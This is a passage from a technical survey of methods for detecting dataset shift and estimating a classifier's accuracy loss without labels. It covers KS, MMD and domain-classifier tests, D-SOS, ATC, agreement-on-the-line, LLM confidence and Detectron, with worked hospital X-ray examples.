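Any compression makes some different images look identical, so this step can in principle hide a shift. The researchers speculate that this is very unlikely unless someone designs the shift to be invisible, and they don't offer their method as a defence against attackers.

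### Comparing the two samples

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time. Let F(z) be the share of a sample with values of z or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' curves:

Z = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|

Suppose 90% of Hospital A's images get a pneumonia probability of 0.5 or less, compared with 70% of Hospital B's, and no other cutoff gives a larger gap. Then Z is 0.2. With 100 images from each hospital, a gap above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level. With 50 from each, the gap would have to exceed 0.27.

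If each image is compressed to 32 numbers, the hospital runs 32 KS tests, one for each number. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, at least one would raise a false alarm 81% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the hospital reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% or less, but it makes weak shifts harder to detect.

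Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles all 32 numbers together. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Rabanser and colleagues used exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones, and set σ to the median distance between points. The squared MMD is

MMD² = (average similarity within the source) + (average similarity within the target) − 2 × (average similarity between source and target)

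If pairs of images from the same hospital have an average similarity of 0.6, and pairs from different hospitals 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. With a kernel of this kind, the MMD is a true distance between distributions, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) explains, so it is zero only when they are the same. To get a p-value, the researchers pooled the images, randomly reassigned them to the two samples many times, and counted how often the reshuffled data gave an MMD at least as large as the original. The calculation compares every pair of images, so it is slow for large batches.

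A domain classifier learns to tell source inputs from target inputs. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label every source input 0 and every target input 1.
2. Shuffle them together and divide them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the 0 or 1.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
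5. Compare that accuracy with chance.

If the distributions are the same and the samples are of equal size, accuracy on n held-out inputs varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. With 400 held-out inputs, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% has a p-value of about 0.02. The method also ranks inputs by how clearly they belong to the target, which helps people see what has changed. Its main weakness, according to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), is that the statistic uses only part of the sample, which makes the test unsuitable for small datasets.

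### Testing the classifier's own outputs

Lipton and colleagues introduced black-box shift detection, which runs the two-sample test on a classifier's predictions. They proved that under label shift, the mix of predictions changes if and only if the mix of true classes does. The proof assumes that the source contains every class that occurs in the target, and that the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it gives each prediction for each true class, is invertible. The matrix is not invertible if, for example, the classifier predicts pneumonia equally often for sick and healthy patients.

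Without the label-shift assumption, a change in the distribution of the classifier's predictions still implies a change in the inputs, because the classifier is fixed. But the inputs can change in harmful ways without changing that distribution. Suppose a new scanner makes the classifier miss ten more pneumonias and raise ten more false alarms. The classifier makes 20 more errors, but the number of positive predictions stays the same, so a test on predicted classes would not detect the shift. A test on the softmax probabilities might still detect it if their values change.

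Testing a classifier's outputs has a practical advantage for judging harm because it doesn't flag shifts that leave those outputs unchanged. This is why the test on internal features flagged a shift and the test on output scores did not in Badea and colleagues' experiment.

Lipton and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by removing a fraction of the fives from the source data. When they removed half, a KS test on the network's outputs had more power than a kernel test on the images. The KS test's power rose as they trained the network longer.

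### How many shifts the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They simulated these changes to the target data:

- Random noise of three strengths.
- Rotation, sideways movement and zoom, also at three strengths.
- Adversarial changes, which are small alterations calculated to make a classifier err.
- The removal of some or all images of one class.
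- Two combinations of changed images with changed class frequencies, one of which left only a single class.

They varied the share of affected data (10%, 50% or 100%) and the number of target images (from 10 to 10,000), and repeated everything on five random splits of the data. These are the shares of simulated shifts that some of the methods detected at the 5% level:

| What the test compares | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
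|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | KS, corrected | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS, corrected | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder's output | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Predicted classes | Chi-squared (compares counts) | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Source or target membership | Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The softmax outputs did best overall, even for shifts that broke the label-shift assumption. This is convenient because anyone with a working classifier already has them. The separate KS tests performed about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction, which surprised the researchers.

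Small shifts were much harder to detect than large ones. With 100 images, the softmax method detected 14% of small shifts, 38% of medium ones and 82% of large ones. With 10,000 images, it detected every large shift but only 54% of the small ones.

Shifts were also easier to detect when they affected more of the data. When the shift affected 10% of the data, the softmax method detected it in 25% of runs with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. When it affected all of the data, the method detected it in 64% and 86% of runs. A shift in only 10% of the images is hard to detect because the true KS statistic, the gap between the two curves, cannot exceed 0.1, while even a single test with 100 images from each hospital requires a gap of about 0.19.

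Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit these cases better. That could work if each affected image looks strange, but it wouldn't work for missing data. Removing half the zeros from MNIST lowers their share from about 10% to 5%, and every image that remains is a normal digit. Across the three removal fractions, the softmax method detected this kind of shift in 7% of runs with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

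The overall figures of 47% and 79% depend on which shifts the researchers chose to simulate. The method detected one of the combined shifts in every run with only 20 images, but detected the weakest noise in only 10% of runs with 10,000 images. Missing that noise might not matter to anyone using the classifier, but each miss still lowers the detection rate, which is calculated as if the test should find every real shift.

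The best method may also depend on the data. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) points out that tests on features are more sensitive to changes in the features, while black-box shift detection was made for changes in class frequencies. It proposes combining the two, because a user rarely knows in advance which kind of shift will occur.

### Labelling the most unusual inputs

Since unlabelled data cannot generally identify accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues judged malignancy with a heuristic that uses some target labels:

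1. Train a domain classifier on half of the source data and half of the target data.
2. Apply it to the remaining halves and test whether it beats chance.
3. If it does, pick out the inputs that it assigns to the target with the most confidence.
4. Get the correct labels for those inputs from someone who can supply them.
5. Measure the original model's accuracy on them. If it is below a limit that the user has set, treat the shift as malignant.

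The researchers report that this method separated harmful shifts from harmless ones in their experiments, and that it needed only one label for every 100 to 1,000 images, or 10 to 100 labels for a batch of 10,000. In one example, they rotated, moved and zoomed the MNIST digits. The model's true accuracy fell as they altered more of the images, and its accuracy on the selected images was also well below its accuracy on the source data.

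The domain classifier selects the samples to examine, but the information about harm comes from their labels. Rabanser and colleagues call access to correct labels a strong assumption. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, agreed and found the ideas about harm too preliminary.

A second problem is that the selected images may not represent the whole target. Suppose 10% of the images at Hospital B come from a portable scanner that leaves an obvious mark. The domain classifier will be most confident about those images, so the radiologist will label only images from that scanner.

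| Images at Hospital B | Share | Error in case 1 | Error in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner | 10% | 30% | 8% |
| Ordinary scanner | 90% | 8% | 14% |
| All images | 100% | 10.2% | 13.4% |
| Images selected for labelling | | 30% | 8% |

In case 1 the heuristic indicates that errors have risen by 22 points, but the overall rise is 2.2. In case 2 errors have risen by 5.4 points, but the heuristic indicates no harm because the patients on the ordinary scanner are older and less distinctive to the domain classifier. The reviewer objected to the submitted paper's related claim that this kind of check gives a worst-case bound on the model's accuracy. Case 2 shows how such a bound can fail, since the inputs that the domain classifier recognises most easily are not always the ones the model gets wrong.

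The heuristic can still find a badly affected group with little effort. In case 1, the hospital should know about the 30% error rate on the portable scanner. But to estimate the shift's malignancy, it needs labels for a random sample of all its images.

### Significant but harmless

Two of Rabanser and colleagues' examples show that a statistically significant shift can be harmless. The rotated objects mentioned earlier come from COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects. The tests correctly found no shift when the researchers mixed all the angles at random, and clearly detected one when the source had views from 0° to 175° and the target had views from 180° to 355°. However, the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles.

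The researchers found the other example by accident, in MNIST's standard division into training and test images, which people had taken to be random. The tests detected a shift between the two parts. Many of the images that the domain classifier ranked as most unusual were sixes, so the researchers compared the sixes pixel by pixel. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. The comparison gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of about 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ (0.05 divided by the 784 pixels). The malignancy heuristic nevertheless classed the shift as harmless, and the researchers described it as "not worrisome".

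### Why p-values shrink as batches grow

A p-value depends on the size of the batch as well as the size of the shift. Suppose a domain classifier can tell Hospital B's images from Hospital A's with 55% accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive the approximate power of the test, where ε is the accuracy above 50% (here 0.05), n is the number of held-out images and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

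power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(0.25 − ε²) )

The constant 0.82 corresponds to a significance level of 5%. With the shift held fixed, the results are:

| Held-out images | p-value if measured accuracy is 55% | Chance of detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 26% |
| 400 | 0.02 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | nearly 100% |

The hospitals, the scanners, the pneumonia classifier and the harmfulness of the shift are the same in every row. A hospital that reads a tiny p-value as a sign of serious harm would worry more simply because it had collected more images. With 100 images, it might be reassured by a p-value of 0.16, which would be just as wrong if the shift were harmful.

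Data from two hospitals almost never have exactly the same distribution, so a test on a large enough batch will nearly always detect a significant shift. A stricter significance level reduces the number of alarms, and *Ensembling Shift Detectors* proposes adapting the level to each dataset because the tests behave differently across datasets. But a stricter level filters out shifts with weak statistical evidence, whether or not they are harmful.

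Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend the domain classifier's accuracy as a complement to the p-value, since it has an interpretable unit and doesn't shrink towards zero as the batch grows. But like the distances between distributions discussed earlier, it doesn't measure harm, because it doesn't depend on the pneumonia classifier's mistakes.

### Testing for worse instead of different

*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) changes the null hypothesis. Its method, D-SOS (dataset shift with outlier scores), starts by assuming that the new sample is not substantively worse than the old one, though the two may differ. This resembles non-inferiority trials in medicine, which check that a new treatment is not meaningfully worse than an existing one.

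The test works as follows:

1. Give every case in both samples an outlier score, where higher means worse.
2. At each possible threshold, compare the share of old cases and the share of new cases that score above it. Kamulete calls these shares contamination rates.
3. Combine the comparisons into a weighted version of the AUROC, which gives more weight to high thresholds, where the outliers are.
4. Shuffle the cases between the samples many times to see how large this number gets by chance. Raise an alarm only if the new sample is worse by more than chance explains.

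Suppose Hospital A has 1,000 scored images and compares them with two new batches of 1,000:

| Share of images scoring above | Old images | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.3% | 4% |

If these are the largest gaps, a KS test flags batch 1, whose gap of 10 points exceeds the about 6 points needed for significance, but not batch 2, whose gap is 4 points. D-SOS should flag only batch 2, which has four times as many extreme outliers as before, because batch 1 has fewer outliers than before.

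Whether "worse" means harmful depends on the score. Kamulete illustrates this with a classic dataset of 150 irises from three species. He divides the flowers in two ways and uses four scores: a domain classifier's estimate of the probability that a flower belongs to the new sample, how isolated the flower is from others, a model's error in predicting its species, and the model's uncertainty about that prediction.

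In the first, Kamulete divided them at random. The domain-classifier score gave a p-value of about 0.004, while the other three scores showed little sign that the new sample was worse. He presents this as a benign shift that an ordinary test would have flagged. The result is weak evidence for his claim, because a random division creates only chance differences, which any test at the 5% level will sometimes flag.

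In the second division, he put the flowers from the most crowded regions of the data into the new sample. The isolation score did not flag the shift, as one would expect for such typical flowers, so anyone using it would have called the shift safe. But prediction error and uncertainty both indicated that the new sample was worse, because two of the species overlap in a crowded region, where the model has trouble telling them apart.

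Of the four scores, prediction error is the closest to malignancy, and it is the only one that needs the correct labels for the new sample. A hospital with those labels could estimate its loss of accuracy directly. Without them, it must choose a substitute such as uncertainty, and D-SOS then shows whether the substitute got worse. (Later tests use disagreement between models for this purpose, in order to ignore benign shifts.)

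Kamulete also ran 3,720 tests on 62 public datasets, using three scores and cross-validation to split each dataset into training and test parts 20 times. The tests show how sensitive each score is to chance variation in the sample, but not how often D-SOS detects a harmful shift in deployment.

The comparison can also go wrong if the old scores come from the scoring model's training data. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so the new sample would look worse even without a shift. R-universe's *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, the manual for Kamulete's software, warns that using such scores makes the test invalid and recommends taking the old scores from a fresh validation set.

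Batch size also remains a problem. The shuffling in step 4 shows how much worse a sample can look by chance, and that amount shrinks as the batch grows, so a slight but real increase in outliers will become statistically significant in a large enough batch. A tolerance in units of loss, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's definition of a harmful shift, doesn't depend on how many images the hospital collects.

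## Experiments that estimate lost accuracy without labels

A tiny p-value shows that Hospital B's images differ from Hospital A's, but not how many points of accuracy a model loses because of the difference. Another family of methods estimates that loss directly from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The identifiability theorem implies that each method depends on some assumption about the shift. Experiments are the main way to find out how often such assumptions approximately hold.

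### Three estimates from the same confidences

Most of these methods start from the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class. Suppose Hospital A has ten labelled images that it kept out of training, and the classifier gets two of them wrong. Hospital B has ten unlabelled images.

| | Confidences, sorted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 | 0.839 |
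| Hospital B | 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.55 | 0.787 |

The average confidence method uses the classifier's mean confidence to estimate its accuracy, which gives 78.7% for Hospital B. This estimate is right if the classifier is calibrated there. But the same method would give 83.9% for Hospital A, where the true accuracy is 80%, so the classifier is overconfident even on familiar images.

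Difference of confidences corrects for this by subtracting the fall in average confidence (5.2 points) from the known accuracy at Hospital A, which gives an estimate of 74.8%. The method assumes that accuracy falls by one point for each point of lost confidence.

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, counts images instead of averaging:

1. Choose a threshold so that the share of Hospital A's images below it equals the classifier's error at Hospital A. Two images in ten must fall below, so any value between 0.66 and 0.74 will do. Take 0.70.
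2. Count Hospital B's images below the same threshold. There are three: 0.68, 0.61 and 0.55.
3. Report that share as the error. The estimated error is 30%, and the estimated accuracy 70%.

Ten images are far too few in practice, because a threshold of 0.67 would have given an error of 20% and a threshold of 0.73 would have given 40%.

The classifier may be right on some images below the threshold and wrong on some above it. If its two mistakes at Hospital A have confidences of 0.86 and 0.58, ATC counts one wrong prediction (0.86) as right and one right prediction (0.66) as wrong, and these two errors cancel. The estimate for Hospital B is correct only if such errors also cancel there, which nobody can check without labels.

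Garg and colleagues tried two scores, maximum confidence and negative entropy (Σ p log p), which is highest when one class gets all the probability. They also used temperature scaling, which rescales the logits by a single constant so that confidence matches accuracy on the source data.

### How ATC did on benchmarks

The tests covered image classifiers and two text classifiers, under several kinds of shift:

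- Nineteen kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. This makes 95 altered copies of a test set.
- New photographs of the same classes, and sketches of them.
- New subpopulations, from a benchmark called BREEDS. The classes keep their names, but the target contains kinds of animal or object that were absent from training.
- Shifts that arose in real data collection, from a benchmark called WILDS. These include satellite images from later years, microscope images from new laboratory batches, and product reviews by new reviewers.
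- Handwritten digits replaced by digits from other collections, including house numbers.

For each target, the researchers compared the estimated accuracy with the true one and averaged the absolute differences. They also tested disagreement between two networks that had the same training data but different random starting points, using the disagreement rate as the estimate of error. These are some of the results after temperature scaling, in percentage points:

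| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC (negative entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet photographs and sketches | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Microscope images of cells | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
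| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Digits | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Animals (Living-17), familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals (Living-17), new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects (Nonliving-26), new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The improvement in precision of ATC's accuracy estimates over the best earlier method ranges from about sevenfold on new ImageNet photographs to almost nothing on the cell images. It is less than twofold on CIFAR-10 and most of the WILDS data, although the paper claims that ATC is two to four times as precise as earlier methods. The error also depends on the choice of score. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, maximum confidence had an error of 2.5 points, about half that of negative entropy, and a user without target labels couldn't have known which to pick.

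Every method did worst on new subpopulations. ATC's accuracy estimates for them were off by about 7 to 18 points across the four BREEDS datasets, which Garg and colleagues acknowledge is a remaining weakness.

### A toy model where ATC works, and a change that breaks it

To explain ATC's success, the paper analyses a classifier with two features. In an X-ray version, the first feature is evidence in the lungs that always points to the correct diagnosis, with a strength spread evenly from 0 to 10. The second is a mark left by the scanner, which usually matches the diagnosis but has nothing to do with disease. The classifier adds the two, counting the mark as 2.5 units of evidence, so it is wrong only when the mark is misleading and the lung evidence is weaker than 2.5.

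At Hospital A, the mark is misleading in 20% of images. The classifier gets a quarter of those wrong, so its overall error is 5%. ATC sets its threshold so that the only images below it are misleading ones whose real evidence lies between 1.25 and 3.75, which are also a quarter of the misleading images. If the mark is misleading in 60% of images at Hospital B, the error triples to 15%, and so does the share of images below the threshold. ATC's estimate is exactly right, although some of the images it counts as errors are classified correctly. In the researchers' simulation of this kind of shift, the other methods gave wrong estimates.

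Garg and colleagues also show that ATC can overestimate accuracy when the range of the real evidence shrinks. Suppose the mark still misleads in 20% of Hospital B's images, but the evidence there runs only from 0 to 3.

| | Evidence at Hospital B that meets the condition | Share of misleading images | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier is wrong | 0 to 2.5 | 83% | 16.7% |
| ATC counts as wrong | 1.25 to 3 | 58% | 11.7% |

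ATC correctly detects that the error has risen, but its estimate of the new error is five points too low. This is a covariate shift within the source's support, so importance weighting on the two features would estimate the error correctly with enough data.

### Regression on distance

Some earlier methods, including ones that Guillory and colleagues and Deng and Zheng published in 2021, use past shifts to estimate accuracy. The user collects several labelled datasets, measures how far each one is from the source, and fits a line that predicts accuracy from distance. Suppose three hospitals with labelled data are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from Hospital A, and the classifier's accuracy on their data is 88%, 84% and 80%, respectively. The line then predicts 82% accuracy for a hospital at distance 2.5.

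The prediction holds only if the new shift reduces accuracy as much per unit of distance as the old ones did. Garg and colleagues tested this on the Living-17 animals by fitting a line to difference of confidences on labelled targets with familiar kinds of animal, then applying it to targets with new kinds. The fit reduced the average error from 24.4 points to 13.3. ATC's error was 10.2 points without such a fit, so a better use of the confidences helped more than labelled examples of the wrong shifts.

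*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a model to predict performance from differences between training and target data, and aims to give an interval that contains the true performance with a chosen probability. For language models, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares sets of prompts using four distance measures, including perplexity, which reflects how poorly a language model predicts a text. It found that prompts shift considerably over time, between groups of users and between places. Estimating lost accuracy from such a distance still requires labelled examples of similar shifts, and any interval learned from past datasets can be too narrow for a new kind of shift.

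### Agreement-on-the-line

When researchers plot the source accuracy of many models against their target accuracy, the points often fall close to a straight line. This line can predict a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it requires target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the line for neural networks without those labels. It measures agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same prediction. Agreement often follows nearly the same line as accuracy.

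The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

1. Take several networks trained for the same task.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on the source and on the target.
3. Transform each rate with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the relationship straighter, and fit a line: Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
4. Put the source accuracy of the network of interest into the same line.

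For CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs in the CIFAR-10 classes, the slope a was 0.857 and the intercept b was −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on the source has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. The line maps this to 1.205, which corresponds to 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to the networks' true accuracies gives 87.9%, so the label-free estimate is about 0.7 percentage points too high.

The second method also uses the agreement between the network of interest and each of the others. Its average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points on the eight shifts where agreement followed a clear line. ATC was about as good on several of these and better on new ImageNet photographs (1.1 points against 2.1), but it was less accurate for networks with low target accuracy. This weakness matters because the shift may have done the most harm in those cases.

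A user can check without labels whether agreement falls on a line. R², which is 1 for a perfect linear fit, was only 0.23 for cancer-tissue images and 0.42 for wildlife-camera photographs. The method's errors on these images rose to about five points, compared with about 12 for ATC. Baek and colleagues state that their method beats earlier ones even in these cases, but average confidence was slightly better on the wildlife photographs.

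Passing the check doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, another set of new photographs, agreement fitted a line almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), but that line differed slightly from the accuracy line. For a network with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%, so the estimate would be four points too high.

The method needs several networks, but checkpoints saved while training a single network can be used instead, with average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on new ImageNet photographs. The agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks, not for random forests or other kinds of model. Nobody has fully explained why they match, so it is hard to predict when the method will fail. If every network learned to rely on the same scanner mark, for example, they could all agree and all be wrong. Some later methods train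 models to disagree.

### Which method leads under which shift

Two recent comparisons show how much the ranking of methods depends on the data. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on images, text and a citation network. Its own method, also called ALSA, places learned reference points among the classifier's logits. Each point raises or lowers the estimated chance that a nearby prediction is correct, so different classes can in effect have different thresholds. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests methods on 18 image shifts. Its own method, FRAP, blends the classifier's predictions with CLIP's and scores each prediction by how well it matches the blend. It then applies a threshold as ATC does.

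Both comparisons include COT, which measures how far the classifier's predicted probabilities have moved by finding the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. COTT is a version of COT with a threshold.

| Comparison | Shift | Best method (error in points) | ATC's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | New ImageNet photographs | ATC (0.8) | 0.8 |
| | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ATC (2.3) | 2.3 |
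| | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | COT (2.4) | 3.9 |
| | Digits on photographic backgrounds | ALSA (2.8) | 13.6 |
| | Office objects from different image sources | ALSA (7.8) | 41.6 |
| | Citation network, later years | ALSA (1.3) | 25.3 |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | New CIFAR-10 photographs | FRAP (2.1) | 12.7 |
| | Corrupted ImageNet | COTT (2.1) | 4.1 |
| | Satellite images | ATC (2.3) | 2.3 |
| | Digits | Difference of confidences (2.0) | 13.8 |

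Over all 18 shifts, FRAP's average error was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for COTT and about 8.5 for ATC, but FRAP had the lowest error on only six. The results in both papers favour methods designed by the same researchers, so neither is an independent test. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1, still slightly below ATC's. CLIP's knowledge therefore gave a useful but modest improvement of about 1.6 points.

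ATC's results differ sharply between papers. Its error on digits was 3.5 points in the original experiments and 13.8 in the 2026 comparison. On new CIFAR-10 photographs, it was 2.9 points in the original experiments and 12.7 in the comparison. Li, Zhao and colleagues included networks from earlier stages of training, which are probably less accurate, and ATC does worse on weak networks. They also trained a different kind of network on the digits. Whatever the cause, a hospital can't assume that a published error applies to its own classifier.

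An estimator can also track changes in accuracy while getting the level badly wrong. For one network on the citation data, ATC's estimates correlated at 0.98 with true accuracy across years but were off by 25 points on average. A user could have seen from these estimates that accuracy was falling, but not whether it was still acceptable.

### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to each token in its answer, and there are many ways to combine these probabilities into one confidence score. In *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), ATC's error in estimating language models' accuracy ranged from about 8 points to more than 20, depending on which confidence score it used.

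For some tasks, no available score may be good enough. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested several label-free confidence scores on Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, and all the scores performed close to chance on long answers. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), GPT-4o's average confidence on unlabelled table rows correlated strongly with its performance across tasks, but the correlation was much weaker for the other models. The paper links this difference to capability, which gives some reason to expect better results from newer models, but it doesn't show that their confidence would equal their accuracy.

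Calibration can also fail when the kind of question changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested models on languages not used for calibration. Raw token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.14, and the paper's best method reduced this to 0.08. A variant that relied on token probabilities did well on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed.

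*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) measures how spread out a model's internal representations are, and finds that they are more spread out for groups of questions with more correct answers. In one set of results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the measure rose from 0.076 when 30% of answers were correct to 0.089 when all were. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it rose from 0.190 to 0.194, with standard errors of up to 0.002. A user would need labelled answers to calibrate the measure separately for each model, and even then it would be almost useless for the smaller one.

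Developers also use a second language model to judge the answers. Suppose the judge approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and approves 62% of a new batch. If a is the true accuracy, then 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.62, so a is 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this corrected estimate remains unbiased when accuracy changes, as long as the judge's two approval rates stay the same, while most other estimators it examines become biased. Requiring the two rates to stay the same is the label-shift assumption, with "correct" and "wrong" as the classes.

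### From benchmarks to a hospital

The benchmark results are not strong evidence for use in a hospital, because the benchmark shifts aren't a fair sample of the shifts that occur in hospitals. All the image comparisons use the same few datasets. The 95 corrupted copies of a test set are also made from the same photographs and share the same labels, so success on all 95 is much weaker evidence than success on 95 unrelated shifts.

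Corruption also doesn't change the correct label, so a blurred photo of a dog should still be labeled "dog". Under concept shift, such as the stricter criterion for pneumonia in the earlier example, the labels can change while the images don't. The confidences, distances and agreement between networks then stay the same, so every image-based method here gives the same result as before, however far accuracy has fallen. A similar problem occurs with text, where two reviewers might write the same words but give different star ratings because one has higher standards. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies shifts in variables that a language model can't capture from the text, and argues that established methods account only for variables it can capture.

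Another risk is that a method's error on a particular shift can be far larger than its average error. Across the ten image and text shifts that Liu and colleagues tested, ATC's median error was about 4 points and its mean about 8, but its error on one shift, the office objects, was nearly 42. A hospital faces one shift at a time and can't tell from the average whether that shift resembles the new ImageNet photographs or the office objects. The average of absolute errors also leaves out their direction, although an estimate that is ten points too high is usually more dangerous than one that is ten points too low.

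A small random sample of labels gives a useful comparison. When true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from n labels is off by about 32/√n points on average:

| Label-free result | Average error | Random labels with the same average error |
|---|---|---|
| FRAP, 18 image shifts | 6.5 points | 24 |
| ATC, satellite images (original tests) | 2.7 points | 140 |
| ATC, new ImageNet photographs and sketches (original tests) | 0.8 points | 1,600 |

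So if a radiologist can label 24 randomly chosen images from Hospital B, the hospital can estimate the model's accuracy about as precisely, on average, as the best method in the 2026 comparison. The label-free methods are more attractive when labels take months to arrive or when there are hundreds of models to check. A hospital can also combine labelled and unlabelled images. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) uses a small labelled set and a larger unlabelled one to evaluate several classifiers together, but it assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, so the labelled images would have to come from Hospital B.

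## Experiments that use model disagreement to detect harmful shift

Agreement-on-the-line compares networks that were not trained to disagree. Other methods search for a second model that disagrees with the deployed classifier. If the second model performs as well on source data but disagrees with the classifier on many target inputs, the source data don't determine the correct predictions for those inputs.

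Suppose Hospital A X-rays nearly all its pneumonia patients with a portable scanner that leaves a mark on the image. One classifier uses opaque patches in the lungs to detect pneumonia, another uses the mark, and both are about 95% accurate there. Hospital B uses portable scanners for all kinds of patients, and the two classifiers disagree on 300 of every 1,000 of its images. Because there are only two classes, exactly one classifier is right about each of the 300. The shift does little harm if Hospital B has deployed the classifier that uses patches, which is probably right about most of them, but if it has deployed the other, most of those 300 predictions are probably wrong. The disagreement rate is 30% in both cases, so it is a sign of possible harm but doesn't show that any has occurred.

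A low disagreement rate doesn't prove that a shift is harmless either, because concept shift can raise error rates without changing the classifiers' predictions. The methods below therefore assume covariate shift.

### Detectron: training a model to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced Detectron in 2023, in *A learning based hypothesis test for harmful covariate shift*. In outline, the test works as follows:

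1. Take the labelled source data and a batch of unlabelled target inputs, and record the deployed classifier's predictions on the batch.
2. Train a small ensemble of new classifiers to be right on the source data and to contradict the recorded predictions.
3. Measure the share of the batch on which they contradict the deployed classifier.
4. Repeat the procedure with batches of held-out source data, to find out how much disagreement it produces without a shift.
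5. Raise an alarm if the target batch produces more disagreement than nearly all the source batches.

Step 4 is necessary because a model rewarded for disagreeing will usually disagree on some ambiguous images, even in familiar data.

The second model, often called a critic, must not give up accuracy on the source to gain disagreement on the target. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, write Detectron's goal as maximising

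α · (disagreement rate on the target) − (error rate on the source)

with α close to 1/N, where N is the number of source examples. With 10,000 source images, one extra source mistake costs 1/10,000. Contradicting the classifier on the entire target batch gains at most the same amount. The critic therefore profits from disagreeing only where it can do so almost for free.

Training a neural network requires a smoother objective than a count of mistakes. Detectron uses the usual cross-entropy loss on source data and, on target data, the average of −log p over all the classes that the deployed classifier did not predict. With three classes, if the critic assigns a probability of 0.8 to the classifier's predicted class and 0.1 to each of the others, the target loss is 2.30. If those probabilities change to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.92, so training moves probability away from the classifier's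 predicted class.

Detectron must fine-tune new models for every batch, so it needs the training data for as long as the classifier is in use. That can be impractical for a hospital that isn't allowed to keep another hospital's patient records.

### From disagreement to a bound on error

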